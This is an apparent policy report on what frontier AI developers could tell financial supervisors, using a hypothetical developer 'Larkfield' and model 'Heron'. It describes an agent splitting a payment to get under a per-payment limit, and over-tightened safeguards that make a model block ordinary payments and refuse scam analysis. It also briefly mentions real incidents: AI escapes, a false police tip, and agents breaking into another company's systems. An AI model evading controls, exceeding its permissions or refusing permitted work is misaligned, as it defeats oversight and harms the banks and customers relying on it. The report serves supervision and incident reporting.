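Authorities also struggle to monitor AI use across the financial system. The FSB's October 2025 monitoring report found that most were at an early stage of tracking AI adoption. They relied largely on surveys and conversations with firms, used different definitions of AI, and had trouble judging how critical a particular AI service was. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms, told the FSB that good practices at individual institutions may not fully address risks such as many firms' dependence on the same supplier.

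### Results of capability tests

Developers test a new model's hacking ability by having it attack a practice network. They can record how often it gets in, how long it takes, what the attempt costs and whether a person helped.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield tests a new model, Heron 4.1, on a practice copy of a mid-sized bank's network. Each attempt costs $400. Heron takes control in 7 of 20 attempts, while the previous version succeeded in 1 of 20, so the average cost of a successful break-in has fallen from $8,000 to about $1,140. Neither figure predicts the cost of breaking into a real bank, because real banks have security staff who respond to attacks and 20 attempts is a small sample. But a sevenfold fall is a good reason for a supervisor to ask whether banks are repairing software fast enough.

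Test results could also make banks' emergency exercises more realistic. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, made up of UK authorities and financial firms, keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios. The FSB's draft describes one from the 2026 edition, in which an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts, and use them for theft and fraud. Larkfield could report which of these steps Heron can do without help. If Heron can get past the controls but cannot create a working staff account, banks would know to watch for that ability in the next model.

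A supervisor needs to know how earlier models did on the same test and what the test conditions were, including whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards. It does not need the method of attack. One report for each major model would usually be enough, with an update if the results change. Results can change without a new release, because better tools may let an old model do more.

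Fraud is harder to test than hacking because its success depends on how people react. A developer could have the model call volunteers, pretend to be their bank and ask for a practice password. The results would depend heavily on who the volunteers were, so developers would need a common test before a supervisor could compare their models.

A model can do well on tests of attack skills without endangering finance. In *Frontier and agentic AI*, the chief executive of Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, writes that the central question for regulators is whether a model's capabilities could materially affect critical financial services. Larkfield cannot answer that question because it does not know which banks still run 20-year-old software, but the banks' supervisors can find out.

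### Incidents and near-misses

When a bank's AI agent fails, the bank can describe that one failure, but the developer can check whether the same version has failed for other customers or in the developer's own tests. The developer may also be able to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in how the bank set it up.

Near-misses in testing could be especially useful. Suppose a Heron agent on a practice payment system has to send €50,000, but the system rejects any payment above €5,000. The agent splits the transfer into ten payments, and a cap on the daily total stops it after the fourth. A bank that limits only single payments would not have stopped the agent, and it has no way of learning about a test at Larkfield. A supervisor who heard about the test could ask every bank with a payment agent whether it also caps the daily total.

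A half-page report is enough to describe the agent's task, what it did, which control failed, which one worked, and which versions behave this way. The developer should also report how many test runs it searched. Anthropic's first three cases came from 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Three cases in 300 runs would be far more worrying. Even with that number, the rate would be a poor guide to ordinary use, because these were hacking tests.

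An incident that affects a financial firm needs a report within hours or days. Near-misses can go in a quarterly summary unless other firms could suffer the same failure immediately. Developers should leave unfixed software flaws out of these summaries.

Developers' reports matter more if banks' own reports do not mention AI. The IIF asked the FSB to state plainly that "AI incident" is not a new reporting category, and that firms should keep reporting an AI failure as usual when it is really a cyber or technology incident. That would spare banks a second form, but supervisors would have to search ordinary technology reports for the ones that involve the same model.

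### Outages, updates and withdrawals

Much of this information is already public. Large developers publish web pages that show whether their services are working, and they announce when they will retire old models. A supervisor could start using this information now without asking permission.

Changes in behaviour are harder to follow. Suppose Larkfield tightens Heron's safeguards so that it refuses to help with fraud. Heron may then also refuse to analyse scam messages for a bank's fraud team, or treat ordinary payments as suspicious. Larkfield knows when it made the change and why, but the bank knows only that its agent stopped working from one day to the next.

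If developers reported the time and version of each model change, a supervisor could connect faults that look unrelated. If three banks report payment problems on the same afternoon, and all three use products built on a model that changed that morning, the supervisor can investigate the change as a possible cause. It could then call other banks that use the model, including those whose problems were too small to report.

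Banks need much longer notice when a developer withdraws a model. The FSB's draft suggested that a bank might continue an AI-enabled service manually if it lost its supplier. The IIF replied that this could be unrealistic for high-volume work, because banks do not keep enough staff in reserve. Their exit plans rely instead on switching to another supplier. If a bank needs four months to test a replacement and the developer gives 90 days' notice, the bank would spend about a month with an untested model or none. A supervisor with a calendar of retirement dates could see that 25 banks faced the same problem in the same month and ask the developer for more time.

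Developers can keep the notices short, giving the version, the date, the change, and how long the old version will remain available. They should report an outage within hours and a planned change in advance.

### How heavily finance depends on a model

Many banks can depend on the same model without knowing it, because they buy from different vendors that all use it. The DFSA's paper warns that nobody can fully assess this shared reliance from the perspective of one firm or country.

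Larkfield knows which vendors are its customers, but may not know which banks those vendors serve. It also does not know about every bank that reaches Heron through a cloud company, and it cannot count the users of a model it publishes for anyone to download. So the authority would have to ask Larkfield which vendors it supplies, the vendors which banks they serve, and the banks how much they rely on the product. The FSB's draft expects firms to document their exposure to AI suppliers in inventories and registers, which would help with the last step.

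Larkfield could also report how much each customer uses Heron, but usage is a poor measure of importance. A bank's chatbot might send Heron two million questions a day about opening hours and lost cards, while its payment agent sends 100,000 transactions. The chatbot would account for 95% of the traffic, but the supervisor would be far more concerned about the payment agent.

A map of these dependencies would also help in a crisis. The DFSA's paper points out that actions that protect one institution can make disruption worse if many institutions take them together. If 20 banks switch off Heron on the same afternoon and turn to the same competitor, that competitor may not have enough computing capacity for them all. An authority that knew this in advance could ask the banks with the best manual alternatives to wait.

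An annual list of vendors and large financial customers, updated after a big change, would be detailed enough for most purposes. The authority does not need prices or the contents of anyone's requests.

### Misuse aimed at financial firms

A developer can sometimes see an attack on several banks before any of them notices. Suppose one user asks Heron to write fake login pages for 12 banks. Each bank may eventually find the page that imitates its own, but Larkfield has all 12 requests in its records. Larkfield should warn the banks directly, since they can act fastest, and also tell their supervisors, who can warn other banks with similar customers.

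An urgent warning to banks needs to include the web addresses, times and method of an attack, and should preferably reach them within hours. A supervisor who wants to follow trends needs only a quarterly count of attacks by kind and by type of firm targeted. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish occasional accounts of misuse they have stopped, but these cover only selected cases, so supervisors cannot tell from them whether attacks on banks are increasing.

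A developer's reports have limits. The developer cannot see how people use models they have downloaded, and it may have agreed with some business customers not to keep records of their requests. It may also mistake a bank's security staff for attackers, because they too request fake login pages when they test their colleagues. If Larkfield reported 1,000 suspicious accounts and 950 belonged to security testers, supervisors would soon stop reading the reports. A developer should therefore investigate first and report only the cases that look like real attacks.

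### What the FSB asks for

The FSB's sound practices cover some of this information, but they are written for financial firms, not developers. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Four of the 12 voluntary practices cover how a firm governs AI as a whole, and the other eight cover how it chooses, tests and runs particular systems. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not develop the draft to deal with the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help.

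Practice 11 of the draft, on cyber and technology risk, calls for firms to share information about "deteriorating or unusual performance" as well as incidents and near-misses. That could cover a lending model that slowly gets worse without causing an incident. But the draft does not call for developers to report anything to authorities.

Under Practice 12, which concerns outside suppliers, banks are to get information through legal disclosures, contracts, certificates and model cards. The draft also suggests that firms, authorities and AI suppliers could work together on model cards for the financial sector, and that firms could explore joint emergency exercises with suppliers. These suggestions come closest to giving developers a role, but developers don't have to follow them.

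The main reported changes in the final text concern AI agents. According to The Express Tribune, the text calls for closer human oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for agents to seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, since a bank that thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to ask before doing something strange. DIGIT reports that the revisions also covered documentation, transparency and suppliers, and that information-sharing remains part of practice 11.

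Developers seem to have taken little part in the public consultation. The FSB (2026) published about 120 responses, including ones from JPMorgan Chase, Visa and some small AI companies, but none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Respondents could ask the FSB not to publish their comments, and the FSB had also consulted technology vendors while writing the draft, so the developers may have contributed in private. The IIF wanted the FSB to recognise developers' role more strongly, and thought this could help establish a common baseline for what they disclose.

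### Are model cards enough?

Model cards, which some developers call system cards, are the best existing source on what AI models can do. A card for a frontier model usually includes the results of hacking tests and describes some of the bad behaviour that testers found. Any supervisor can read it for free.

The card is much less useful for the other kinds of information. A developer typically writes it for the model's release, so it cannot include later outages, incidents or misuse. It does not list the vendors that have built products on the model. Models are also hard to compare from their cards, because each developer chooses its own tests. If one model succeeds in 70% of its developer's hacking tests and another in 50% of a different set, the second may still be more dangerous. A bank supervisor might also need only two pages of a card that can run to more than a hundred.

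The FSB's draft mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification requires an outside audit. A certificate shows that a developer has orderly procedures, which is worth knowing before a bank signs a contract, but it does not show whether the model can break into the bank's systems.

### A sample notice

A supervisor could get most of what it needs from a one-page notice every quarter, with urgent messages in between. In the example below, Larkfield sends its notice on 4 December 2026, three days after the update that made the Dutch bank's agent block ordinary payments. A vendor had built the agent on Heron. The last column is a judgement based on what developers already publish and what they can see in their own records.

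| Field | Larkfield's entry | Could a developer complete it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron 4.1, available since 1 December 2026 | Yes |
| Changes | Stricter safeguards against helping with fraud; not tested on payment screening | Yes |
| Previous version | Heron 4.0 remains available until 1 June 2027 | Yes |
| Hacking tests | Took control of a practice bank network in 7 of 20 attempts (Heron 4.0: 1 of 20); $400 an attempt, safeguards off, no human help | Yes, if it runs such tests |
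| Fraud tests | Persuaded 9 of 60 volunteers to reveal a practice password by phone | Partly: developers have no common test |
| Incidents at financial firms | On 1 December, agents from two vendors blocked ordinary payments; likely cause is the new safeguards; both vendors returned to Heron 4.0 | Partly: it depends on what vendors report |
| Near-misses in testing | Four in 52,000 test runs; in one, an agent split a payment to get under a limit | Partly: it can count only those it finds |
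| Outages since 1 September | Two, the longer lasting 47 minutes | Yes |
| Financial customers | 140 firms directly, and 22 vendors that sell to financial firms | Partly: cloud companies have customers of their own |
| Critical uses | Six vendors' products screen or send payments; number of banks unknown | No: vendors and banks have this information |
| Misuse since 1 September | Closed 31 accounts that targeted financial firms; warned five banks | Partly: it cannot see private copies or unrecorded requests |
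| Urgent contact | Duty officer, available day and night | Yes |

Larkfield could complete six of the 12 entries today and make a reasonable attempt at five more. Even an honest and well-organised developer would have to leave a gap in the remaining entry, on critical uses.

The notice would be useful despite its gaps. The Dutch supervisor could ask the 22 vendors which banks run payment agents on Heron 4.1 and advise those banks to go back to 4.0 until Larkfield has corrected the safeguards. It could also tell the Dutch bank the likely cause for its final report.

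The entry on changes also contains a warning that no bank could have given. Larkfield had made the model more sensitive to signs of fraud without testing the effect on payment screening. If the vendors had known this on the morning of 1 December, they might have tried the new version on a few hundred old payments first.

### Would supervisors be able to use it?

One objection to notifying supervisors is that they have too few staff, and few of those can evaluate a frontier model. A notice that nobody understands could even do harm if banks assumed the authorities had dealt with the problem.

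But most of the sample notice requires little knowledge of AI. Bank supervisors are used to version dates, outages, supplier lists and incident summaries. The volume would also be manageable. Four notices a year from each of eight developers, plus 20 urgent messages in total, would come to 52 documents, or one a week. A small team could read them and send a summary to colleagues who supervise individual banks. Authorities in different countries could share the work instead of all reading the same notices.

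The objection is stronger for capability tests. A supervisor may not know whether 7 successes in 20 is alarming, or whether the practice network resembled a real bank's. It would need help interpreting these entries from a technical body, such as a government institute that tests AI models, and ideally from a bank's security staff.

Some authorities are gaining experience of their own. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) includes lessons from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, two FCA programmes for firms trying out AI. Supervisors learn from such programmes how firms use AI and where it goes wrong, but are less likely to learn how to judge a hacking test. What they learn would help them interpret an entry about incidents or updates.

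Supervisors could also use AI to sort the notices and compare them with banks' incident reports. In the IIF's 2026 survey, 81% of firms used AI to automate or support the governance of their AI models. An authority that uses AI to review notices should not rely on Heron to assess Larkfield's, and a person should still decide whether to call the banks.

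## What has to stay confidential, and how can it be protected?

Unrepaired software flaws, methods of attack and customers' data should mostly stay out of supervisors' files, because supervisors can do their job without them. Secrecy laws in the United Kingdom and the European Union protect the rest fairly well. In the United States, a developer that no financial authority supervises has weaker protection and should get a promise of confidentiality before it shares information. These laws don't stop hackers, and they give a developer little protection from lawsuits over what it admits.

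### Five reasons for secrecy

Larkfield's one-page notice of 4 December would do little damage if it leaked. The supervisor's follow-up questions are more delicate because the answers could be sensitive for five reasons, each of which has its own remedy.

- Trade secrets. A competitor would like to know how Larkfield trained Heron and what exactly the new safeguards look for. A supervisor rarely needs either, so the best protection is not to ask.
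- Details that help attackers. A full record of how Heron took over the practice bank network would serve as a manual for doing it again. The score, 7 out of 20, would not. Larkfield can report the result and show the method only to the few people who can use it for defence.
- Customers' data. The logs of the faulty payment agents contain names, account numbers and payments. Larkfield can remove these before the logs leave the company. The names of its 140 financial customers are harder, because it may have promised to keep them confidential. Supply contracts commonly let a supplier disclose what the law compels, but nobody compels a voluntary notice, so Larkfield would need its customers' consent.
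- Evidence for lawsuits. Suppose an email shows that engineers knew on 28 November that nobody had tested the safeguards on payment screening. It explains the fault, and it would also help a bank sue. Deleting the awkward sentence would remove what the supervisor most needs to know, so only legal protection helps here.
- Facts that move share prices. If the fault will cost Larkfield its largest customer, anyone who hears early can trade on the news. This secret only has to last until Larkfield announces it. Until then, few people should know, and they should not trade.

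### Supervisory confidentiality in the United States

Supervisory confidentiality is a financial authority's legal duty to keep secret what it learns from the companies it oversees. It encourages banks to be frank and keeps a supervisor's private doubts about a bank from starting a run on it.

In its rules, the Federal Reserve defines confidential supervisory information as non-public information that it creates or obtains through supervision, investigation or enforcement and that relates to a supervised financial institution. Examination reports and supervisory letters are typical examples, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its exemption 8 covers this kind of material.

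Larkfield falls partly outside the definition. Its entry about blocked payments relates to supervised banks, so the Fed could probably treat it as confidential, but a hacking test on an imaginary bank relates to no supervised institution. In August, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed its own category of confidential supervisory information, which also covers records concerning a "supervised entity", according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). Larkfield would have a much stronger claim to protection if regulators examined it as a bank's service provider.

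A company that volunteers information can rely on exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from any company. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this includes information a business normally keeps private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. The Fed has a procedure for anyone submitting information to request confidential treatment. Larkfield should use it and get the promise in writing before sending anything. A journalist could still challenge the use of the exemption in court.

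Giving the Fed a copy also does not make the original confidential. Gibson Dunn notes that the definition excludes documents that a bank prepares for its own business purposes and keeps in its possession. By the same reasoning, a court could order Larkfield to hand over its internal test report even if the Fed had to keep its copy confidential.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to information about cyber threats. Information that companies share under the act is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The act also limits the sharer's liability and preserves legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers out of court (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). It restricts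 regulators' use of the information against companies as well (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025).

The act covers signs of an attack and defensive measures. Larkfield's warning about fake login pages for 12 banks would qualify. Its report on the faulty update probably would not, since there was no attack. Larkfield would also have to check how it sends the information. The liability protection for telling the federal government generally depends on using a Department of Homeland Security system, so an email straight to the Fed might not be protected.

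The act lapsed in autumn 2025, and a stopgap now keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected after a lapse, but a developer planning quarterly notices can't rely on a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

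US secrecy rules can also stop useful information from getting back to AI vendors. If a supervisor privately warns a bank about Heron 4.1, the bank may need permission to pass the warning to its vendor. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have proposed letting banks disclose such information without prior approval in certain circumstances, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). This would help with AI faults, because the vendor is often the one that can switch back to the old model.

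### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law is clearer about information that companies volunteer. Under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA and the PRA may not disclose non-public information about anyone's business that they receive for their work, unless the people concerned consent or the law provides a specific exception. The duty applies whether or not the company had to provide the information. An official who breaks it commits a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids an authority to release. Larkfield would therefore have much the same protection as a bank. If it briefed the Treasury instead, it would have to rely on the Act's ordinary exemptions, and the exemption for commercial interests does not apply when publication is in the public interest.

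The EU treaties forbid officials of EU bodies from revealing professional secrets, including information about companies and their business relations. This duty applies whether or not the company is supervised. DORA adds secrecy rules for information that authorities receive under it, and banking law does the same for national supervisors. The public can request documents from EU bodies, which must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest.

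The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this protection in 2018, in a case about Germany's financial supervisor. It held that information in a supervisor's files is confidential only if it is not public and its release would be likely to harm whoever provided it, a third party or the system of supervision. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years. This should be only a minor concern for AI developers, since few people will want to copy a model that old.

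The partial release of the Canadian banking regulator's email about Mythos shows how disclosure laws work in practice. Developers should expect similar releases to reveal that they spoke to the authorities, and perhaps roughly what about.

### Is a store of unrepaired flaws too dangerous?

The IIF opposes a duty to report AI-related vulnerabilities, partly because nobody has exploited them yet, which generally makes them more sensitive than incidents. An incident report describes a gap that the bank has probably already closed, while a vulnerability report may describe one that attackers could still use.

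Past breaches support the IIF's warning against collecting such reports in one place. In 2013 hackers broke into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in its products, and the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it four years later. Financial supervisors are vulnerable too. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading staff emails, including some about the condition of banks, for more than a year.

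US bank regulators have since accepted part of the criticism. In July 2026 they said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive information, use alternatives such as on-site reviews, and tell banks within 72 hours if their data was compromised (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). The promise is in an unenforceable memo, as Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, whereas a binding rule requires banks to notify regulators within 36 hours.

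Supervisors do not need to collect the technical details of software flaws. In the case of the flawed file-transfer program that 201 banks use, the program's maker needs those details because only it can write the repair. The supervisor needs to know that an urgent repair is coming on, say, 14 December, so that it can ask banks to have staff ready. It may be better not to name the program until then. A hint used to save an attacker some searching, but an attacker with a model that finds flaws by itself could need little more than the program's name.

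The most dangerous file would combine a description of the flaw with a list of the banks that have not repaired it. A supervisor needs that list only after the repair is available, to see which banks are late. It should keep the list separate from any technical description and delete each bank's entry once the bank has made the repair.

The IIF also worries that supervisors would receive too many reports to act on, which is a reason to set a high threshold for reporting. If each of the 201 banks reported 50 open flaws, the supervisor would receive 10,050 reports, many of them about the same few products. If developers instead warned it only about severe flaws in software that many banks use, there might be 20 warnings a year. The developer already has a store of the flaws its model found, and a copy held by the supervisor would give attackers a second target. That is a good reason not to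 make a copy, but the developer can still tell the supervisor that the flaws exist.

### Candour, lawsuits and what aviation did

Hoefer observes that a candid incident report can also help a plaintiff. A company that expects a lawsuit will therefore ask its lawyers to write the report, and the supervisor will learn less from it.

Aviation had a related problem. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their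 licences. So in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, gives an example of incident reporting in aviation. Accascina once clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction. He thought he had been cleared to enter, but the controller had told him to remain clear. No harm followed, but he reported the mistake because another pilot could easily make it too.

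In aviation incident reporting, NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The FAA waives its fines for inadvertent violations that pilots report within 10 days, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders get no such protection. NASA keeps individual reports confidential but publishes the lessons from them in a database and bulletins that any pilot can read.

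The independent recipient is the feature that carries over best to AI. A technical institute could receive reports and pass the lessons to financial authorities, as long as nobody could order it to hand over the original reports. In the United States, the NIST centre would be a natural choice, but it is less convincing because its staff report informally to a White House office.

Removing names protects AI developers less well than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report about an agent that found a real visa form when the practice copy failed to load would still point to Anthropic. Removing names could protect individual engineers, or smaller firms that use AI agents. For developers, waiting until there are enough cases to combine would help more.

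Limited immunity works less well in finance than in aviation. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it could otherwise fine them. The Fed generally can't fine Larkfield, so immunity from the Fed would give the company little reason to report. Useful immunity would have to come from the Federal Trade Commission, the enforcers of AI laws or a legislature. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a legal safe harbour against liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a deposit that developers get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. A company that deposited $20 million and got back $4 million a year would have a reason to keep reporting for five years.

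Immunity from private lawsuits would go further than aviation does, and it could leave injured customers without compensation. A better compromise would keep the report out of court but leave the logs and emails available. US aviation law treats accident investigations in roughly this way. Lawyers in a suit for damages can use the facts from a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, but not the Board's conclusions. US banking law also lets a person give privileged material to a bank regulator in the course of a supervisory or regulatory process and keep the privilege against everyone else. A voluntary briefing might count as such a process, but Larkfield's lawyers would want the regulator to confirm that first.

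The 10-day limit would also need to run from discovery rather than from the event. Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and by then a limit that ran from the event would have expired. No rule can remove one difference from aviation, which Justin Philip Flores pointed out in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see a violation on radar without a report, whereas the public learned of recent AI escapes only when the companies disclosed them. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of such disclosures. Immunity is easier to defend when a company that stays silent runs a real risk of being found out.

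### An industry version

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, has proposed a system modelled on NASA's. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near-misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted the proposal. According to Cybersecurity Dive, participants would notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours and notify the exchange within four business days. They would publish a preliminary report within 30 days, subject to security concerns.

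The draft has the deadlines but lacks the protections that encouraged pilots to report incidents. TinyFish notes that reports would go to the alliance instead of an independent body, and that companies that disclose would get no formal safe harbour. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", so a central bank might receive the published lessons but have no right to the reports. Accascina wants reports to be confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, and does not want the company involved to decide alone whether publication is safe. That rule would suit financial supervisors, who can usually act on the lessons without seeing the reports.

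The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also thinks voluntary channels suit near-misses better than formal incident reporting does. It has an interest in keeping mandatory duties narrow, but aviation's experience supports its view of near-misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. Finance could combine a duty to report incidents that harm a financial firm with a protected channel for near-misses.

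### When the developer sells shares

Going public changes what a developer must disclose and to whom. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The public version, which followed on 26 October, must not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important.

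The filing openly describes general dangers, but these warnings give a supervisor little information about what a particular model did recently. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's own technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Another risk is that models develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, 2026, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*). Anthropic also expects that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

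Warnings can also mislead investors if the risk they describe has already happened. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in 2018 that security failures could harm its business, after it had found a flaw exposing users' data on its social network Google+. Shareholders sued, a federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed AI developer could face the same argument if it describes an agent's escape as only a possibility when one has already happened in a test. This gives companies a reason to publish incidents, but also to have lawyers check the wording closely.

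A company listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. As Merken and Scarcella explain, the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The rule concerns dangers to the company's own systems and data. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the clearest harm was to Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in under this rule even if it had been listed.

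Materiality to investors is also a poor guide to what matters for banks. Alphabet takes in roughly $1 billion a day, so a faulty Gemini update that blocked payments at 40 small banks for 90 minutes might cost it almost nothing. Bank supervisors would need to know about the incident even though Alphabet's investors would not.

Sometimes, though, investors hear too early. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that bank groups want the SEC to drop its disclosure rule and Congress to keep the law on confidential threat-sharing. The groups have an interest in avoiding bad publicity, but early disclosure can help criminals. In 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the lending-software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the attack. The US attorney general can authorise a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or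 public safety, but few incidents will meet that test.

Under the SEC's rule on selective disclosure, Regulation FD, a listed company that tells brokers, fund managers or certain shareholders something material must also tell the public. The rule does not normally apply to briefing supervisors, so Larkfield could brief them privately even if it were listed. Because banks trade shares, the rule often applies to telling them. If a listed Larkfield had to warn five banks about something material, it should first get each bank's express agreement to keep the information confidential, which the regulation allows.

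A few authorities are also investors. The Swiss National Bank, an FSB member, owns billions of dollars' worth of US shares, including Alphabet's. Its staff should keep a developer's briefing from whoever manages those shares.

Individual officials may not trade on what they learn either. A 2012 US law expressly applies insider-trading rules to federal employees, and European and British law covers anyone who holds inside information. An authority should therefore record who attended a briefing and stop them from trading in the affected companies until the news is public. It should do this even if the AI developer is not publicly traded, because news of a severe software flaw could move the share price of the company that makes the software or of a bank that depends on it.

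### Sharing with rival states

The Financial Stability Board's members include China and Russia as well as the United States and its allies. The Board's charter creates no legal obligations, so it could not punish a member for passing a briefing to its country's intelligence service. A developer should therefore assume that whatever it tells all the members will reach every member government.

This concern is concrete for software flaws. Since 2021 China has required software makers to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers have argued that China's intelligence services see these reports. US agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, after an internal review. Chinese and American banks would have equal reason to worry about a report reaching the other country's government.

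Supervisors normally protect confidential information by sharing it only with particular partners. EU banking law lets them give it to a foreign authority only if that authority guarantees equivalent secrecy. The test mainly covers the written law, and a secrecy law may not stop a government that is determined to get the information. The IIF says that rules on reporting, disclosure and information-sharing differ by country, so a warning may not reach other countries quickly.

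A developer could tell every FSB member what kind of attack a new model can carry out, how that compares with the last model, and what banks should do about it. It could discuss test methods only with authorities that have the expertise and a binding duty of secrecy, where export controls allow. The basic message must be useful by itself, because many countries will receive nothing else.

Security teams already use a set of labels, called the Traffic Light Protocol, to mark how widely information may be shared. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is labeled "TLP:CLEAR", so anyone may share it. The strictest label, red, restricts information to the people in the meeting. The labels have no legal force, but with them recipients don't have to guess what they may pass on.

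### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered detail: more for some recipients than for others | Sharing across borders; warnings to banks | Several harmless hints can add up to a harmful one |
| Oral briefing | Early news about what a model can do | People remember figures badly, and their notes may still become public |
| Inspection without copies | Test reports and logs | Slow, and costly for distant authorities |
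| Delayed publication | Lessons from incidents; flaws awaiting repair | Companies have reasons to keep extending the delay |

Tiered detail should be the default, because it takes little effort and works for a written notice. Inspection suits cases where a supervisor doubts the summary. An official could visit Larkfield's office, or use a screen that does not allow downloads, to read the full record of Heron's 20 attempts, and leave with only a judgement about whether the test was realistic. An authority generally can't release a document it never held, and a hacker can't steal that document from the authority. Larkfield would have to promise to preserve the record, because otherwise it might be gone when the supervisor came back with another question.

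Delayed publication needs a fixed date. Security researchers often set a publication date when they report a flaw. A developer could publish a hash of an incident report at once, as Anthropic did for unrepaired flaws, and publish the text after 90 days, unless an independent body agreed to a longer delay.

Oral briefings are reasonable for a first warning, but they are also the most tempting option for a developer because they leave the least evidence. If Larkfield told a supervisor in November that the safeguards were untested, and nobody wrote it down, the two might disagree in January about who knew. The supervisor should at least keep a dated note of the main points and let Larkfield correct it.

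## Who gains an advantage from early or selective disclosure?

Large American banks gained the most in 2026, because they could search their own systems with Anthropic's Mythos months before the big British banks could. AI developers can gain too, since a warning about a powerful model also advertises it. A one-page notice gives nobody much of an advantage if every authority gets it at the same time. The serious disputes have been about access to the model itself.

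### Which banks got Mythos?

Anthropic gave early access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's 11 outside launch partners were all American, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

Other large US banks soon followed. Trump administration officials encouraged them to use the model to look for flaws, according to The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing* (2026). S&P Global reports that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon confirmed on earnings calls that they had access, while euro-area banks still had none on 8 May. Smaller American banks also had to wait. Fifth Third, a regional bank, received its invitation in June, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026).

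Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive on 16 April, but three months later the big British banks still had no date for access. Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the UK government on AI in finance, said the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the UK operations of American lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Those American lenders could therefore use Mythos to check their software, an advantage their big British competitors lacked.

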